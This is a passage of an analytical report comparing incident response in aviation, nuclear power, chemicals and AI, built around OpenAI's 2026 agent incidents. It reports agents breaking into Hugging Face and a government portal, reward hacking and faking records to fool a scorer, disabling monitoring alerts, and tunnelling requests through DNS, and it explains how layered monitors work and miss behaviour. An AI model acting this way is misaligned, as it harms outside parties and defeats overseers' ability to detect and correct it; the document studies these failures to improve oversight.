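Reward hacking is a better candidate. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem found in all current leading models, and says it has patched most forms but some still slip through. It also says the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Staff therefore expected agents to cheat sometimes when a task was broken, and they dealt with this case by case as part of normal training work. NASA treated foam in much the same way. But for Vaughan's idea to apply, OpenAI must also have relaxed a stricter standard because nothing bad had happened, and no public document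 shows that it did. The 80 or more losses of control alleged in the California case could provide that evidence if the documents show what staff decided after each one.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so they paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring. If they had come to regard such behaviour as normal, they would have had less reason to pause access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its responders linked the company's own agents to the Hugging Face incident. One part of the company was therefore learning from odd behaviour in the same period that another part was missing it.

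### Identity

The most useful evidence about identity would be something like the TEPCO report that cited the company's own good maintenance as a reason not to worry about losing power. Nothing comparable from OpenAI has become public.

The closest evidence is testimony from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for assessing and limiting dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the moment calls for humility, which does not come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He wrote that safety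 work in such a culture starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

A responder who shared that optimism might well have thought a quick repair was enough on 5 July. But Robinson's published criticism is about the culture in general and does not connect it to that decision, and he wrote it after the failures were public. He also complained about the company's speed, writing that it "sprints from one launch to the next". As with Boeing, it is hard to separate confidence from schedule pressure because both would produce the same haste.

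### Were staff overruled, was nobody looking, or was it all too new?

Perhaps people understood the danger but lost the argument, and sensemaking had little to do with it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to products. The two employees' e-mails about monitoring and Robinson's essay contain similar complaints. Together these are good evidence that some staff thought the company's priorities were wrong and that executives knew it, but poor evidence about what happened in June and July. No public evidence shows that anyone asked to stop the ExploitGym run and was refused, and the on-call staff themselves advised continuing. OpenAI does have a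 reason to prefer the account in which nobody understood the warning, since overruling one would make the company look worse.

The lack of monitoring explains the events of early May better than any theory about interpretation, because people could not misinterpret behaviour they had not seen. It cannot explain why people who did see the agents' behaviour did so little. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, teams at OpenAI failed to raise alarms over what they observed in late May, though the company's own report does not establish whether this is true. The gap in monitoring also needs explaining, since OpenAI already had the monitoring method. It may have left research runs unmonitored to save money, or assumed that work inside a sandbox needed less monitoring.

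The most sympathetic explanation for the missed warning signs is novelty. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and two of the flaws they used in the package service were unknown even to its maker. But much of what led up to the attack was familiar. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, and ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. Novelty explains why nobody predicted an attack by 700 agents, but it is a weaker excuse for not asking what the notes were for.

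These explanations can each be right about a different event.

| Event | Explanation the record favours | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first notes and probing, 8–13 May | Nobody was monitoring | An alert from May that someone had closed |
| Sighting by an internal team, around 26 May | Undecided | A record of whom the team told, and the reply |
| Security alert, 27 June | Routine | Notes showing that staff wanted to stop the run |
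| Outage and repair, 5–7 July | Routine | Evidence that leaders knew about the message board |
| Employees' e-mails about monitoring | Priorities | Executives' replies showing that they thought the risk was small |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, April 2025 | Routine, helped by favourable scores | Evidence that a launch date decided the matter |

### How AI differs from older hazardous industries

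NASA's original standard allowed no erosion of the O-rings, so Vaughan could trace each step away from it. AI developers often have no such standard. OpenAI points out that it sometimes wants an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it difficult to say during training which shortcuts count as cheating. Normalisation in the strict sense is therefore a weaker explanation here, since people cannot drift from a standard they never had. Routine has a stronger effect, because people without a standard fall back on the nearest category. Even the rules about internet access varied from run to run. The agent that used a stranger's Hugging Face access on 13 May was in a run that allowed internet access, so its being online was not an anomaly.

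Developers also replace their models within months, whereas the shuttle's booster joint stayed in service for years. A departure has less time to become familiar, which again makes slow normalisation less likely. But past success becomes a worse guide, because the good record belongs to a model the company no longer uses. Barkett and colleagues therefore want separate safety evidence for each new generation. Problems can also outlast a model. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control.

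A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, running agents with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A model's good record with customers is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a research run without those protections.

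A third difference is that AI developers record almost everything. Columbia's managers had blurred film of the foam strike, while after July OpenAI could review millions of records of agents at work. In principle this weakens structural secrecy, because anyone with access can search old data for something new. But nobody can read it all, so software selects what people see. In OpenAI's expanded system, as Business Today describes it, one layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. If those layers have no category for some behaviour, the whole company may miss it, so routine matters more here than it did at NASA. Complete records also make hindsight bias worse, because an investigator with millions of transcripts to search can find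 something that looks like a precursor to almost any failure.

The last difference is that an AI agent may act to hide what it has done, which has no parallel in the older cases. By contrast, an eroded O-ring looks eroded to anyone who inspects it. In July some agents tried to alter their own records to fool the automatic scorer. They said so in their recorded reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have caught them. In a later and more troubling case, OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts during two coding tasks, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in October in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. The company was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

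Concealment strengthens false assurance, because a lack of alerts may mean that nothing is wrong or that an agent has stopped the monitor from raising them. It also removes evidence that could challenge anyone committed to the view that a model is safe. But if an agent hides its actions well enough, staff have not misread anything, because the information is out of their reach. Better sensemaking would then help only if it led them to check the monitor itself.

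### Trial and error, and the case for gradual deployment

Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to delay building much more capable systems until there is a science that can show they will make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation, even though an irreversible loss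 of control would do more harm than any single meltdown.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier statement in which the company argued for its approach. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, and it now thinks it was more cautious with its early model GPT-2 than the model's abilities warranted. It now expects steady progress. It argues that if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, while society has time to adapt.

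This is a serious argument, and the history of older industries partly supports it. Aviation and nuclear power owe many of their rules to accidents, so the industries Robinson holds up as good practice also learned by trial and error. Limited internal use of the long-running model is a good example of the method working, since it revealed failures that no test had caught.

The method works only if failures stay small, somebody notices them, and the next system is similar enough to the last for the lesson to apply. The July incident fit none of these conditions well. It reached another company, and staff had missed or misjudged the smaller failures before it. It also came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a gradual release could not have limited the harm. Robinson's argument is strongest here, because the experiments had become hazardous before there was anything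 to deploy.

### The missing fieldwork

No published interview study, staff survey or fieldwork appears to have tested any of these mechanisms inside a leading AI company. METR and Redwood's researchers were studying the agents. The other available sources are company reports, leaked e-mails, legal claims and statements by former staff.

Barkett and colleagues suggest analysing the departures of 2024 to 2026 together and looking for agreement between independent accounts. The three people they name, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all left OpenAI, so their agreement would be weak evidence about other developers. Former colleagues may also have formed their views together. People who are content with their employer's safety work rarely resign and write about it, so a study of departures would mostly collect critical accounts.

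A better study could follow the example of Macrae's work at the British airline. A researcher would sit with on-call staff at an AI developer for months and record how they interpreted each alert before anyone knew the outcome, including the hundreds of alerts that no incident followed. The company would have to let an outsider observe its mistakes and publish them.

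## How does incident response differ between aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and AI?

Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies must let outsiders examine some of their mistakes, while AI developers can mostly choose whether to do so. The table sets out the main arrangements, using American rules for nuclear power and chemicals and the position in December 2026 for AI.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AI |
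|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Accidents, and listed events such as a fire in flight | Emergencies, forced shutdowns, damaged safety barriers | Releases that kill, seriously injure or do $1 million of damage; inside the company, near misses too | In law, mostly actual harm or signs of catastrophic risk; at OpenAI, also severe monitoring alerts |
| Who may stop the operation | The captain; the regulator can ground a fleet | Licensed operators; the regulator | The company; regulators, by emergency or court order | The company |
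| How soon an outside body must know | Immediately, in the United States | One, four or eight hours | Eight hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027; two to 15 days under the EU code |
| Who investigates | An independent state body | The plant's owner and the regulator | The company; a federal board in the worst cases | The company, with outsiders if it invites them |
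| How others learn of it | Public reports; a database of confidential reports | Public event reports; confidential peer review | Public reports on the cases the board takes up | Company posts, outside researchers and the press |

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation. The country where an accident happens must investigate it through a body independent of its aviation regulator. Investigators have unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so they do not assign blame. They must send the other countries involved a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final report within a year if possible. A country that receives a safety recommendation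 has 90 days to report what action it will take or explain why it will take none.

American aircraft operators must tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately about certain events, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody was hurt. Many smaller events are reported to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because one airline's warning had not reached others. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

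NASA has run the US aviation reporting system since it opened in 1976, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could penalise them. NASA removes their names before it publishes anything. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

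From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. That is good evidence that the whole system works, but weak evidence for any one part, because engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records of about 944,000 airline flights at the airport since October 2021. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have run the same search on existing data before the collision. Aviation is very good at collecting reports of trouble, but someone still has to decide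 when thousands of harmless encounters add up to a danger.

### Nuclear power

An American nuclear plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report events such as a shutdown that its licence requires, and eight hours to report others, such as serious damage to one of the main barriers that contain radioactive material. The plant must also submit a written report on most such events within 60 days. These deadlines are long-standing but may change, because President Trump ordered the commission in May 2025 to overhaul its rules within 18 months.

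Nuclear power's rules on when to stop are more unusual. A reactor's licence lists conditions that must hold while it runs, such as a minimum number of working pumps. When a condition is not met, the operators must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the licence allows, usually within a fixed time. They must act even if nobody has shown that the breach makes an accident likely. The engineers who wanted pictures of the space shuttle Columbia had no such rule to support their request.

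Nuclear operators also inspect one another's plants. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other plants to watch each plant at work, and it grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see them and they affect insurance premiums. Companies accept this partly because a meltdown at one plant would threaten all the others.

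Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The regulator was also tightening its rules during this period, so peer review accounts for only part of the decline.

The worst American case since Three Mile Island happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where a stuck valve in 1977 had been a warning of that accident. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor the peer reviewers caught it. In autumn 2001 the NRC suspected that parts on top of the reactor vessel were cracking, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that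 concern for the owner's costs had influenced the delay, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The licence rule covered known equipment with known limits, so the burden of proof moved back to the people who were worried when a crack was suspected but nobody had measured it.

### Chemicals

Companies must notify the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated Texas City, within eight hours of an accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million of property damage. A separate workplace safety rule, in force since 1992, covers near misses. It requires a company to start investigating within 48 hours if an event could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, but the company decides which events meet that test. The company must keep its report for five years but does not have to send it to anyone, so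 a neighbouring refinery may never hear of it. BP did not investigate its abnormal start-ups at Texas City, although the rule was more than a decade old by then.

The CSB cannot fine a company, shut a plant or write regulations, but its published findings and recommendations sometimes change an industry's practice. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard in 2007 on where to put trailers and another in 2010 on measuring process safety. The second standard counts leaks that hurt nobody, which directly addresses the mistake of judging explosion risk by the injury rate. These examples don't show how many explosions the changes prevented.

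The board can do little when the recipient of a recommendation declines to act. In 2006 it asked the federal workplace safety agency for a national standard on combustible dust. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. The agency began writing a standard in 2009 and dropped the project in 2017. The White House's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed closing the board.

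### What the law requires of AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

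California's law covers models used only inside a company, because its definition of an incident does not depend on release. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely, including on internal use, but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

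It is doubtful whether the July break-in at Hugging Face was a critical safety incident under California's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The best argument for including it is that some agents practised faking their own transcripts, which could fall under the fourth kind of incident. But the faking was meant to fool a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that it did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

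The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadlines at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that would be 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

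The European rules are weaker on internal models. The act generally applies once a company puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before then. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in July, but the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release and may fall outside the act.

Some odd behaviour fits none of these definitions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly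 either. Yet similar behaviour, with agents leaving notes where nobody expected them, preceded the July attack.

OpenAI now has a voluntary system for reporting unintended model behaviour. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six examples, any employee can flag a case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs investigating. Simple cases should become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Larger investigations can take longer. The company also says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

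OpenAI's reporting system resembles the pilots' in letting anyone report an event that did no harm. The important difference is that pilots report to NASA, which neither employs them nor regulates airlines, while OpenAI's staff report to their employer, which then decides what to tell the public.

Deadlines of this kind also don't shorten the time before discovery. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, on 10 September. A strict rule could have removed most of that 30-day delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the access sooner.

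### OpenAI's new response rules

The escalation rules that OpenAI promised in its August report will set a response for each severity level. They will specify which teams must take part and who may order a pause, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected outsiders and approve a restart. In August the company was still developing most of this.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which is already in use, staff should pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. These alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged can end the experiment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra,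 its next model. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check this claim, because their inquiry did not cover the company's planned reforms.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot by hiding its requests in DNS traffic, the look-ups that computers use to find internet addresses. OpenAI detected this as quickly as it had hoped, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Two of OpenAI's findings, reported by Mediafax, may help explain why. The monitor had rated the severity of some similar cases too low. Also, when an agent did not get the information it had requested, reviewers had sometimes concluded that its attempt to reach the outside world had failed, even though its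 requests had gone out. Like the on-call staff in June, these reviewers had noticed the event but misread it.

By November OpenAI was relying less on that judgement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containment during research and closer checks at each later stage. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are closer to a reactor's automatic shutdown than to a review by on-call staff. They should work well for a boundary that engineers can define, such as a connection to the internet, but are less useful for something like the message board, where the agents were using permitted credentials on a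 permitted service.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind the attack. Stopping the work completely was difficult. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

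In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added a third in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi, saying that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

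OpenAI paused training again in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second halt in three months and linked it to agents' activity on government websites, while Mediafax linked it to the DNS incident. The model involved in that incident will not return to training. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

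These pauses cost money and delayed research, which makes them better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But they were all reactions to trouble or new capabilities that had already appeared, and the September incident happened through a route that the August improvements had left open. The company also set its own conditions for restarting, whereas a nuclear plant's licence specifies beforehand which failures require a shutdown and what conditions must be met before the reactor restarts.

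OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These would be modelled on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it also raises the question of who, apart from the developer, would judge whether a safety case was good enough.

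### An outside inquiry on the company's terms

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the closest AI has come to an air accident investigation. The main difference is who controls the inquiry.

| | Air accident inquiry under Annex 13 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to hold one | The law requires it | OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July |
| Scope | Investigators decide | Seven agreed questions, over dates OpenAI chose |
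| Evidence | Unrestricted access to wreckage and recorders | Data that OpenAI supplied; no use of the main model |
| Time | 30 days for a preliminary report, often a year or more for the final one | Six days on site in three visits; report after 28 days |
| Publication | The investigating state | METR, after OpenAI could remove anything not already public |

The late data changed what the researchers understood. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit, in mid-August, they received 1,196 selected by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. It was actually part of the name of an agent that had been organising much of the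 work. METR substantially revised its account after each return visit. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have been less complete and wrong about one of the main participants.

The redactions seem to have mattered less. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Unlike an air accident investigator, it also relies on companies to invite it in. METR says it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

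Some of the comparison favours METR. Its 28 days are close to the time allowed for a preliminary air accident report, which usually contains much less analysis. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. The NTSB also depends on the industry it investigates, because engineers from manufacturers and airlines help it interpret the evidence. But the board leads those engineers and writes the conclusions itself, and a manufacturer cannot limit the inquiry to certain dates.

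Shortly before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had asked for much more than the agreement provided. It called on developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it wanted: to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR based its case on the Hugging Face incident and on its May 2026 report on frontier risks, which had recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The inquiry at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, two of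 the questions METR thought most worth asking.

Even the full version would largely leave out the people involved. METR's questions are mainly about what the models did, what their reasoning was and how training produced it. Air accident investigators also ask what the crew, the controllers and the managers knew, and why their decisions made sense to them. Nobody independent has asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and an investigation confined to the agents would not cover that question.

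### Noticing, interpretation and reporting

Sorting the arrangements by the failure they address shows that little of the new AI law would help staff understand an odd event while it is happening.

| Arrangement | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Pilots' confidential reports; OpenAI's wider monitoring | Noticing |
| Shutdown limits in a reactor's licence; OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Interpretation, by deciding beforehand what to do when in doubt |
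| Peer review between nuclear plants | Both, by bringing in people who are used to a different plant |
| Independent investigation | Interpretation, but only after the event |
| Notification deadlines in all four sectors; OpenAI's disclosure timetable | Reporting only |
| Automatic halts and the 35-second stop | Acting quickly once someone, or some software, has recognised a problem |

Incident reports can help others notice warning signs if they reach the right people. Knowing about United's near miss would have helped TWA's pilots. California's law is not well designed for sharing such warnings, because it exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. Another developer might learn that some kind of incident had occurred, but not which behaviour to look for in its own records.

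The alert of 27 June shows the difference the 30-minute rule could make. No reporting law would have applied that day, since nobody had been harmed and the scan looked like an ordinary security matter. Under the rule, if the monitor had rated the alert as severe, staff could have let the run continue only if they established that the alert was false. The alert was correct, and staff had already worked out that the agents were communicating through the package service, so they would have been expected to pause the run even if they still thought the behaviour was harmless. But the rule depends on the monitor's severity ratings, and some of those were still wrong in September.
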